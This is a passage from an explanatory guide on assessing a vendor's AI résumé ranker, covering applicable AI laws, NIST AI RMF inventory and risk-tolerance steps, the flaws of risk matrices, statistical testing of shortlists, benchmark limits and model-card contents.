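California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. A system card can serve as that report if it contains the required information. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Neither law would help the hiring company much, even if the vendor had built its ranker on one of these models. The model's developer could comply by reporting on whether the model helps people to make weapons, without testing how it treats job applicants.

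### Audits and examinations

New York City's Local Law 144 is the rule most likely to require an ordinary employer to get an audit. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. An employer that breaks the law can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one.

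Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, AI companies have promised to use outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise is more likely to face embarrassment than a fine. Neither measure is aimed at employers who buy software.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework in 2026 to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI, particularly generative AI and AI agents. Examiners can look at testing, documentation, outside suppliers and internal audit, and expect stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. The framework does not create a separate certificate or require banks to set a separate risk tolerance for AI. In practice, though, it can affect a bank almost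 as much as a rule, because a bank that cannot show an examiner how it tested a system may receive a critical finding.

The table compares the laws that carry penalties.

| Law | Applies from | Who must act | What they must produce | Who sees it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | January 2026 | Developers and deployers | Nothing in advance, but information if the state investigates | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues |
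| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Documentation, notices and explanations | Customers and applicants | $20,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2027 | Mainly developers | Technical documentation and instructions | Regulators; deployers get the instructions | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | August 2025 | Model developers | Model documentation | Regulators and companies building on the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
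| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Safety framework and release reports | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and incident reports | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Independent bias audit, public summary and notices | The public and candidates | $1,500 per violation |

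### What customers ask for

Customers can also require any of the tools by contract. Dhiman says that US agencies and procurement teams increasingly expect the NIST framework as a baseline, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has become the usual way for an organisation to certify how it governs AI.

An organisation can apply much of the AI RMF to a single system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the organisation manages its AI work. Its requirements include assessing risks and, for systems that could seriously affect people, the impact on them. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, and the certifying body checks the organisation every year in between.

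A certificate can still cover less than a buyer expects. The organisation chooses which part of its business to certify, and it can leave out controls if it justifies doing so. A vendor's certificate might cover the team that runs its customer-service chatbot but not the team that builds the résumé ranker. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and for the *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls the vendor uses and explains any it has left out. A certificate also does not prove that the vendor complies with the EU AI Act. Dhiman stresses that voluntary certification and legal conformity are not interchangeable.

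A vendor with 300 customers who all ask how it manages AI would probably spend less on one certificate than on answering 300 questionnaires. The hiring company has only one system to assess, and would learn more from a contract that entitles it to test results for each group, notice of updates, and access for an auditor than from the certificate. If the vendor refuses all three, the certificate does little to replace them.

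### The hiring company in New York City

Suppose the hiring company is recruiting for an office in Manhattan. It first needs to settle whether Local Law 144 covers the way it uses the ranker. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human conclusions. If no recruiter looks at applicants below the cut-off, the company is relying on the output alone to reject them. If recruiters read every résumé and treated the rank as a minor consideration among several, the law would probably not apply. The company might be tempted to describe its process that way, so the assessor should check what recruiters do on a busy day.

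If the law applies, the duty falls on the company, not the vendor. The vendor may already have paid for an audit based on other employers' data. The company can rely on that audit when it first uses the ranker, because it has no data of its own yet. It must contribute its own records to later audits that draw on other employers' data.

Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. A company that used the ranker for 250 working days could face penalties of roughly $125,000 to $374,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. If 2,000 of the applicants lived in the city and none received a notice, the maximum penalty for those failures would be about $3 million.

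Other duties depend on where the applicants are from and where else the company operates. The Colorado and California rules could apply to applicants from those states even though the job is in Manhattan. The EU AI Act would matter if the company also used the ranker to recruit in Europe. The frontier laws do not apply because the company has not developed a frontier model. Local Law 144 does not require the company to follow the AI RMF, buy from a certified vendor or obtain a model card.

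The required audit also leaves gaps. The auditor will compare groups A and B if they are men and women, but need not if they are people under and over forty. The law does not require results by age, even though federal law prohibits age discrimination in hiring.

Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark either. The company could publish a summary showing that the ranker selects women at half the rate of men and keep using the ranker without breaking this law. However, any woman it rejected could use the summary as evidence in a discrimination claim.

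## Starting the assessment: inventory, risk tolerance and context of use

Once a company knows which laws apply to it, it can start the assessment. The early steps need no testing and little technical knowledge. Mistakes at this stage are easy to fix but hard to notice later, because every test that follows depends on these steps.

### Listing the systems

Under Govern 1.6, an organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems and gives that work enough resources. The hiring company knows about the résumé ranker because somebody proposed buying it. But an inventory compiled from purchase orders will miss any AI feature that a supplier adds to software the company already uses, and any free chatbot account that an employee opens.

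| System | How it arrived | What it does | Owner | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranker | Proposed purchase | Determines which 1,000 of 10,000 applicants a recruiter reads about | Head of recruitment | High |
| Interview summaries | New feature in the video-call software | Writes notes that recruiters use to compare candidates | Head of recruitment | Middle |
| Free chatbot | One recruiter's personal account | Condenses long résumés | Nobody, until the company finds it | Suspended |
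| Spam filter | Part of the email service | Occasionally hides an applicant's message | IT manager | Low |

The chatbot is an example of *shadow AI*, meaning employees' use of AI tools that their organisation does not know about. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) describes a British case from 2023, in which civil servants were already using generative AI tools widely for drafting when the Cabinet Office warned them not to enter sensitive data. The paper also cites a survey by UpGuard, in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. UpGuard sells security products and has an interest in alarming figures, but a company would still need to check for shadow AI even if the true share were far lower.

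Expense claims and sign-in records will reveal some of this use. Asking staff, with a promise not to punish them for their answers, will probably reveal more. Salahuddin and colleagues compared five governance frameworks, including the AI RMF, and concluded that none covers shadow AI in enough practical detail for governments. Their comparison deserves some caution, since they credit the AI RMF with an "Explain" function it doesn't have. But they seem to be right about shadow AI, because Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory without explaining how to find what is missing from it.

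### Who decides and who can stop the system

Under Govern 2, everyone knows who is responsible for AI risks, and those people have the authority and training to deal with them. Even a well-run organisation can fall short of this. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that in government the IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have a defined job, but none of them is responsible for employees' everyday use of AI.

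It helps to name an accountable person instead of a department. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, suggests a good test for banks: could they name the individual accountable for each AI agent in a critical process without first making a phone call?

At the hiring company, the head of recruitment owns the ranker, and the chief operating officer approves its use and accepts the risk. The compliance manager can suspend the ranker without asking either of them. The head of recruitment would be a poor choice for that role, because they would have to explain why vacancies were taking longer to fill after a suspension.

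The power to stop a system is of little use without a fallback. Without the ranker, recruiters would have to read about 40 résumés each working day. At three minutes each, this would take two hours, which the company could manage. An employer with a million applicants a year would need 50,000 hours, so it might be unable to switch off the software even if it had the right to.

### Risk tiers

Under Govern 1.3, an organisation uses its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management each system needs. Many organisations do this by sorting systems into tiers and requiring more work for the higher ones. The hiring company might require test results for each group and an executive's signature for the high tier, a two-page review for the middle tier, and only an inventory entry for the low tier.

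The OCC's framework for bank examiners, which does not bind banks, illustrates how a bank might sort its uses of AI into tiers based on the consequences of failure, how much authority the AI has to act, and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse the decision and how sensitive the data are. It adds that a bank may reassess a use when something material changes. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has also published risk tiers for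 examiners at the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks.

By these criteria the ranker belongs in the high tier, even if its model is simple, because it can end an application without a recruiter seeing it, and the applicant has little chance of reversing the result. If recruiters read every résumé and used the ranking only to decide where to start, the same software could reasonably be placed one tier lower.

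Risk tiers that are too broad can hide large differences. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s, when markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, although some of it was ordinary corporate bonds and some was repackaged mortgage securities. Similarly, a company that put all its recruitment software in one tier would treat a tool that ranks candidates the same way as a calendar.

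### Setting tolerances before the tests

Under Map 1.5, an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. The work under Govern 1.3 already depends on these tolerances, although NIST does not explicitly say they must be set before testing.

The company should also date and sign its tolerances before anybody sees a test result, because the result could influence the limits it chooses. Suppose the tests show that group B's selection rate is 0.76 of group A's. If the company has already spent months on the purchase and the head of recruitment has promised the staff some relief, a limit of 0.75, which the tool would pass, will start to look sensible. The company can change its tolerances later for a good reason, but it should keep the old figure and the reason on file.

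The hiring company sets two tolerances, both for a shortlist of 1,000:

- an *impact ratio* of at least 0.80
- at least 75% of shortlisted applicants judged qualified

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The figure of 0.80 follows the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. At a ratio of 0.80, group B would get 348 of the 1,000 places instead of the 400 it would get at equal selection rates. Its selection rate would be 8.7%, against 10.9% for group A. If the groups are equally qualified, the company has agreed in advance that 52 people in group B may lose a place each year. A ratio of 0.90 would reduce this to 25. Executives who are uncomfortable with a loss of 52 places should raise it at this stage of the assessment.

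For the second tolerance, the company must also define "qualified" in advance. It decides that two recruiters will judge each résumé against the job's written requirements, without seeing its rank. If at least 1,000 applicants are qualified, a shortlist that only just meets the tolerance gives unqualified people 250 places that qualified applicants could have had.

Each tolerance detects failures that the other misses. If only 30% of applicants are qualified, a lottery would meet the first tolerance but fail the second. A list of 1,000 well-qualified people, all from group A, would meet the second but fail the first.

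### Purpose, people and setting

Map 1 to Map 3 cover what the system is for, who uses it, whom it affects, and what it should achieve. The easiest mistake is to copy the purpose from the vendor's brochure. "Finds the best talent faster" is useless for an assessment because no test result could contradict it. The hiring company might write this instead:

> The system is meant to rank applicants for office jobs by how well their résumés meet the written requirements, so that recruiters read the top 1,000 each year. It is not meant for ranking applicants for driver or warehouse jobs, or for decisions on pay or promotion.

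This sets the scope (Map 3.3) and names the task (Map 2.1), and a tester could check whether the ranker does it. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests adding who may operate the system, which data it may access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it.

The recruiters are the users, and the people affected include all 10,000 applicants, especially the 9,000 whose résumés nobody will read. The company should talk to some of these applicants, or to a job centre or disability group that knows their difficulties. The company should also describe the setting in the busiest week of the year, when a recruiter has 200 résumés waiting and will be tempted to skip the rechecks.

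Under Map 3.1 and 3.2, the company examines the benefits and costs, including non-financial ones. If recruiters no longer have to read 9,000 résumés a year at three minutes each, the company saves 450 hours, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job. It has to weigh this modest benefit against the price of the software, the cost of the audits and the risk of a lawsuit. The case for the ranker would be stronger if it also chose better candidates than tired recruiters do, but the company can only find that out by testing it.

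### Tracing the parts from other suppliers

Under Map 4, the company maps the risks of every component, including other companies' software and data. The vendor may have built its ranker on another developer's language model, bought the program that extracts text from résumés, and trained the system on the past decisions of employers it will not name. Each part can fail separately. For example, the fault that drops 20 applicants a year comes from the text extractor, so a test that feeds clean text directly into the model would not reveal it.

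Ordinary purchasing checks cover little of this. Salahuddin and colleagues note that government buyers check cost, the vendor's stability and contract performance, but not where an AI model's training data came from or how long the supplier keeps users' data. The hiring company should ask the vendor for a list of components, with their suppliers and versions, and ask what happens when any of these changes. If the vendor won't answer, the company should record the risk as unknown. It should also record its own controls for each component, as Map 4.2 requires. For the extractor, the control is that recruiters recheck résumés with unusual layouts.

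### Estimating impacts, and the trouble with grids

Under Map 5.1, the company estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad. NIST lists possible evidence, such as past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, and feedback from outsiders.

Many organisations put these estimates into a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, attribute its popularity partly to its apparent simplicity and transparency. But a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order.

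Suppose the company uses a typical five-by-five grid to score the two faults from the start of the hiring example: the misread layouts and the faulty update that affects about 830 people. It then multiplies each fault's two scores.

| Fault | Likelihood score | Severity score | Grid total | Average harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread layouts | 5 (every year) | 2 (10 to 99 people) | 10 | 20 people |
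| Faulty update | 2 (once in 5 to 20 years) | 3 (100 to 999 people) | 6 | 83 people |

The smaller risk gets the higher score, so a manager who can fund only one repair would fix the wrong fault. The error comes from treating the scores as quantities. Moving from 2 to 3 on the severity scale means about ten times as many people affected, but it raises the score by only 50%.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that such errors are a general problem. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. Cox also found that when more frequent risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

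A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a grid has two levels on each side, divided at a 50% chance and at 50 people harmed. One risk has a 40% chance of harming 35 people, so its expected harm is 14. It falls below both lines and rates "low". Another has a 60% chance of harming 15 people, and a third has a 10% chance of harming 65. Their expected harms are only 9 and 6.5, but each is above one line and rates "medium". The grid ranks the largest risk last, whereas a coin toss would rank it above either of the others half the time. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this mixture of frequent small risks and rare large ones is quite common.

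Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices but accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, which suggests that better users would get better results. Talbot also objects that Cox's paper used poorly defined scales. Clearer definitions would help with disagreements between raters, but they would not correct the ordering. The scales in the hiring example have exact boundaries, and the grid still ranks the two faults in the wrong order.

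A better-designed matrix helps somewhat. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants. A matrix was not always better than plain text for presenting risks, but labels rising in multiples could make one easier to understand. If each step on both scales meant a factor of ten, and the company added the scores instead of multiplying them, the two faults would get the same score, which is an improvement, although one is still four times as large as the other. Colour is also a problem. Researchers at the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, found that people favoured actions that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. The group recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform.

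*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* argues for replacing the scores with ranges and probabilities. The hiring company could write that misread layouts affect 10 to 40 people a year. It may not know whether to expect a faulty update every two years or every hundred, which gives an average of anywhere from 8 to 415 people affected a year. The ranges overlap, so the company can't yet be sure which risk is larger. It now knows to ask the vendor how often its updates have failed, a question that a score of 6 on a grid would not have raised.

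### The risk register

A *risk register* is a list of risks with an owner for each. It lets senior managers compare AI risks with the organisation's other risks. In the NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) explains how technology risk registers can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. This is easier if the entries give numbers of people or sums of money rather than colour ratings.

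The hiring company starts with three entries.

| | Unequal selection | Rejection of qualified applicants | Too much reliance on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen | The ranker places people in group B below equally qualified people in group A | Unqualified applicants take places on the shortlist from qualified ones | Recruiters accept the ranking and skip their own checks |
| Likelihood | Unknown until the company has results by group | Almost certain to some extent | Likely in busy weeks |
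| Size | 52 places a year at the tolerance | 250 places a year at the tolerance | 15 more people a year, if nobody rechecks unusual layouts |
| Tolerance | Impact ratio of at least 0.80 | At least 75% of the shortlist qualified | None yet |
| Owner | Compliance manager | Head of recruitment | Head of recruitment |

The same applicant can appear in more than one column, so the company should not add the numbers together.

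Reliance on the ranking is the easiest of the three to overlook because the software may be working as designed. Salahuddin and colleagues describe the same problem in government, where officials who accept AI output without scrutiny can cause failures even when the system works as designed. The company has no good measure of this reliance yet, so it should leave "none yet" in the register, with a date for deciding on one, rather than invent a percentage.

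### The first decision

The company now knows enough to make the initial go or no-go decision that NIST expects after Map. It could reasonably decide not to go ahead, because the ranker would save only a quarter of one job. It could also drop the cut-off and have recruiters read every résumé in ranked order, which would remove most of the danger to applicants but also most of the saving.

The chief operating officer approves testing because the ranker might choose better candidates than the recruiters do. The approval does not cover using the ranker on real applicants, and it depends on the vendor supplying results for each group and a list of components. If the vendor refuses, the company will have lost a few weeks of work, but no applicants will have been affected.

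## Testing the system and stating how sure the results are

The hiring company now has a register of three risks and permission to test the ranker. It still has to decide what to measure, which résumés to use, and how many of them to have people judge. NIST calls this work *TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), and most of it falls under the framework's Measure function.

### From the risk register to a test plan

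Under Measure 1.1, the company starts with its most significant risks. It makes sense to test for both the rejection of qualified applicants and unequal selection from the start. The rejection of qualified applicants looks larger in the register, at 250 places a year against 52, but unequal selection could get the company sued.

| Risk | Measure | Source of the data | What the company cannot measure |
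|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of qualified applicants | Share of the shortlist that two recruiters judge qualified | Random sample of the shortlist | How well the rejected applicants would have done the job |
| Unequal selection | Impact ratio, which an auditor will calculate | Group records for all applicants | Results for groups on which it holds no data |
| Too much reliance on the ranking | Share of planted résumés with unusual layouts that recruiters recheck | Test files added in a busy week | Habits that recruiters form after months of use |

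The last column is the record that Measure 1.1 calls for. It should be specific, because a general warning that "all tests have limitations" would not help the chief operating officer decide anything.

Under Measure 2.3, the company demonstrates how the system performs in conditions similar to those in which it will be used. It can do this by running last year's 10,000 applications through the whole system, using the files that applicants originally uploaded and the same cut-off. Those applicants already have their answers, so the test cannot affect whether they get a job. However, next year's applicants may differ from last year's, and the company may later want to use the ranker for other jobs. Under Measure 2.5, the company therefore documents how far its results apply beyond the conditions in which the developer built the technology.

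Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. The vendor should therefore not choose the sample, and neither should the head of recruitment, who wants the purchase to go ahead. The compliance manager can draw it at random.

### When a score does not measure what its name says

Suppose the vendor advertises a "job-fit accuracy" of 94%. It got this figure by showing the model résumés, each paired with a job advertisement. In half the pairs, the person had held the advertised job, and in the other half, the vendor had picked the advertisement at random. The model told the two kinds of pair apart 94% of the time.

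A random advertisement usually comes from a different occupation, so a model can do well on this test by telling occupations apart, such as nursing and accounting. The hiring company's applicants nearly all want similar office jobs, and the company needs to know which of them are good. The vendor reported its figure honestly, but the figure doesn't measure how well the model identifies the good applicants among them.

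*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the concept in its name. Under Map 2.3, an organisation identifies and documents how it will check construct validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, published guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends that evaluators define the concept precisely in advance, state what the definition leaves out and explain why their chosen tasks represent the concept.

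The company's own measure has a similar weakness. Its recruiters will judge whether a résumé meets the written requirements, not whether the applicant can do the job. An applicant who used a chatbot to work every requirement into the résumé may pass, while a capable applicant who writes badly may fail. "Qualified on paper" would be a more accurate name for the measure. The company can later check these judgements against how well the people it hires do the job.

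### The four stages of TEVV-Athlon

NIST has drafted a method for building such tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft, numbered AI 200-2, on 7 August and invited comments until 6 October. The method produces a custom assessment called a TEVV-Athlon, in which "Events" and "Tools" yield data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages, which the hiring company might apply as follows:

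1. *Articulate and organize.* The company states what it needs to know: would the ranker give it a better shortlist than its recruiters produce now, without putting group B at a disadvantage?
2. *Define and construct.* It decides that "better" means a larger share of people qualified on paper, and builds a test from last year's applications.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the ranker, and recruiters judge the sample.
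4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* It works out what the results mean for the purchase, including what they leave open.

Marks, a risk consultant, thinks the last stage may matter most to compliance staff, and suggests they ask what the evaluation proved instead of whether the system passed. A company in a hurry will be tempted to stop after the third stage, which gives it a number.

Marks also praises the draft for not giving organisations a standard list of tests. The drawback, as with the AI RMF itself, is that a vendor can design a TEVV-Athlon that its product will pass. A buyer therefore needs to see the objectives from the first stage as well as the results.

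### Why a vendor's benchmark score may not carry over

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2, draft, January 2026) gives guidance on using benchmarks to test language models and AI agents. It covers choosing a benchmark to suit the objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but thinks they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

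The International Network's guidance builds on that draft. It advises evaluators to read the test questions where possible and check that their difficulty suits the purpose. It also advises them to consider *contamination*, which occurs when developers train a system on a benchmark's contents or format, so that it scores higher than it would on new material. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk. NIST's AITE programme withholds its test data from models before testing them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme is starting with large vision language models, so the hiring company could not look up its résumé ranker there.

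A vendor can also distort a score without contamination. Marks reports that the TEVV-Athlon draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it. A vendor that spends a year tuning its ranker to one benchmark will probably raise the score more than it improves the ranker.

Even an accurate score from a well-designed benchmark can fall sharply when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the vendor tests its model on 1,000 résumés, half of them from qualified people. The model marks 450 of the 500 qualified applicants as qualified, but also 50 of the 500 unqualified ones. It is therefore right about 90% of the applicants it marks as qualified.

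At the hiring company, perhaps only 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants are qualified. If the model makes errors at the same rates, it will mark 1,800 people as qualified correctly and 800 wrongly, so only 69% of the people it marks as qualified actually are. A buyer should ask what share of the vendor's test cases were qualified, then redo this calculation with the share among its own applicants.

### How sure the company can be of 80%

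The ranker produces a shortlist of 1,000 from last year's applications. The compliance manager draws 200 of these at random, and two recruiters judge each one. Each recruiter spends three minutes per résumé, which comes to 20 hours in total. They find 160 applicants qualified, or 80%.

A different random 200 might have given 77% or 83%. A *confidence interval* is a range that allows for this luck in sampling. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages, runs between the two values of

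(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.80), n is the sample size (200), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 74% to 85%. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true share.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here, but it fails badly in small samples with proportions near 0% or 100%. If all 20 applicants in a sample were qualified, it would give an interval of 100% to 100%, wrongly implying certainty. The Wilson interval would be 84% to 100%.

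The estimate of 80% meets the company's tolerance of 75%, but the lower end of the interval, 74%, does not. The company must therefore state before the test which of the two figures has to meet the tolerance. The table shows how often a ranker would pass under each rule with a sample of 200.

| True share qualified | Chance of passing if the estimate must reach 75% | Chance of passing if the lower end must reach 75% |
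|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | Below 1% |
| 75% | 54% | 2% |
| 80% | 97% | 33% |

If the company relied on the estimate, it would sometimes buy a ranker that falls short, while relying on the lower end of the range would usually lead it to turn down one that is good enough. For a high-tier system, the stricter rule seems right because a wrong purchase would mostly harm rejected applicants. A larger sample would make that rule less likely to exclude a good ranker. With about 560 judged résumés, which would take 56 hours, a ranker with a true share of 80% would pass about four times in five.

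The company should also fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding résumés until the lower end of the interval reaches 75%, a poor ranker has many chances to pass by luck. Under the stricter rule, the register entry after 200 résumés should read "80% (74% to 85%), tolerance not yet demonstrated".

### This shortlist or the next one

If the recruiters judged all 1,000 people on the shortlist, the results for that list would have no sampling error. But the company mainly wants to know how the ranker will do next year, and it still wouldn't know that.

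NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes between *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that the uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor's model that leads a benchmark by a small margin may therefore be no more accurate than its rivals on similar questions outside the benchmark.

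NIST also shows that models can behave differently on two sets of tasks even when their average scores are the same. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on reading simple tables and on spotting invalid logic. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

This matters for a ranker built on a language model. One product might always misjudge the same fifth of its shortlist, such as people who have changed careers, while another makes different mistakes each time it runs. The company could find and correct a consistent fault, but inconsistent mistakes would leave the result partly to chance for applicants near the cut-off. It can check for inconsistency by running the same 10,000 files twice and counting how many names on the shortlist change.

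### Telling two versions apart

Suppose the vendor releases an update, and a sample suggests that 78% of the new version's shortlist is qualified, against 80% for the old one. A drop of two percentage points would mean 20 fewer qualified people on a shortlist of 1,000, so the company wants to know whether the drop is real.

It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With separate samples from each version, the number of judged résumés it needs per version is roughly

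(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

The needed sample grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Shares to tell apart | Judged résumés per version | Recruiters' time for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 58 hours |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 218 hours |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 | 1,300 hours |

The work in the last row would take nearly as many hours as the ranker saves in three years, at 450 hours a year. The company cannot reasonably do this for every update, and it should be sceptical of a vendor that announces a two-point improvement from a test on 500 résumés.

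The comparison takes less time if both versions can rank the same applicants. If their shortlists share 900 names, those 900 cannot cause any difference in quality. The recruiters need to judge only the 100 people unique to each list, which takes 20 hours. If they find 60 qualified people in one group and 40 in the other, the shortlists differ by exactly 20 qualified people, apart from the recruiters' errors of judgement. The result holds for that pool of applicants and is weaker evidence about next year's.

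The same method would help the company compare the ranker with its recruiters' existing shortlist. The International Network says that such baselines should also be statistically sound. A company that tests its software on 1,000 résumés but its recruiters on only 30 will not learn much about which is better.

### Checking the tests

Under Measure 2.13, the organisation evaluates whether its measures and testing processes work. A confidence interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, so it cannot show whether they do.

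In the hiring example, suppose the two recruiters agreed that 150 of the 200 applicants were qualified and disagreed about 20. A third recruiter judged ten of those 20 qualified, which brought the total to 160. Counting every disputed applicant as unqualified would have given a result of 75%, and counting them all as qualified would have given 85%. The recruiters' disagreement therefore creates about as much uncertainty as the sampling does, and the company should report both. It might also find that most of the disputes concern one vaguely worded requirement, which it could rewrite before the next test.

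An organisation facing 1,300 hours of reading may want a language model to judge the résumés instead. The International Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. If the judge and the ranker use the same underlying model, both might undervalue foreign qualifications, and their agreement would then look like evidence that the ranker is right. NIST's list of questions about AI measurement includes how to validate such judges.

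### Whether the tool helps the people who use it

The tests so far concern the ranker's shortlist, but the company's recruiters will use that shortlist to hire. An *uplift study* measures whether people do a task better with AI than with what they would otherwise use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened draft guidance on these studies, SP 2400-801, for comment from 24 November to 22 February. The International Network refers evaluators to suggestions from RAND, a research organisation, for designing uplift studies rigorously.

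The hiring company could divide last year's applications into 20 batches of 500 and ask recruiters to pick the best 50 from each. The recruiters would use the ranker on ten batches chosen at random, and would have the same time for every batch. Other recruiters would then judge the people picked, without knowing which batches were handled with the ranker.

Even with a good ranker, recruiters might choose only slightly better than they would without it. For example, 80% of the ranker's own shortlist could be qualified, compared with 75% of the candidates recruiters choose unaided, yet recruiters using the ranker might reach only 76% because they overrule good rankings and accept bad ones. The company might then gain more from training its recruiters than from buying a better model.

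A small team makes such a study harder to interpret. If the company has four recruiters and the two most careful ones get all the batches with the ranker, their care will look like a benefit of the ranker. Each recruiter should therefore work on some batches with the ranker and some without it, and never see the same applicant twice.

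## Writing and reading a model card

The hiring company can test the ranker on its own applicants, but these tests cannot show what data the vendor trained it on or what the vendor designed it to do. The company has to learn that from the vendor's model card.

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine parts. They wanted it to serve many readers, from developers choosing between models to people harmed by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

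### The nine parts

The entries in this table are for an imaginary résumé ranker.

| Part | What belongs there | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | "Our latest AI ranking engine" | "Version 3.2, March 2026. Version 3.1 ranked two-column résumés too low" |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | "For all your hiring needs" | "For ordering office-job résumés. Do not use it to reject people unread" |
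| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that could change the results, and which of them the developer tested | "Works for everyone" | "We tested sex, age and file type. Disability may matter too, but we had no data on it" |
| Metrics | Measures, thresholds, and how the developer estimated uncertainty | "Industry-leading accuracy" | "Share of the top tenth that two recruiters judged qualified" |
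| Evaluation data | Which test data the developer used, why, and how it prepared them | "Real résumés" | "12,000 résumés sent to 12 US employers in 2025, in their original files" |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | "Proprietary" | "Confidential records from 40 employers. 61% men, 4% with foreign qualifications" |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations, with margins of error | "94%" | "Men 81% (78% to 84%), women 78% (74% to 81%), women over forty 71% (61% to 79%)" |
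| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, who would suffer them, and what the developer did about them | "We take fairness seriously" | "Qualified people may lose a chance at a job. We remove names, but hobbies can still reveal sex" |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | "Use responsibly" | "We have not tested résumés in Spanish" |

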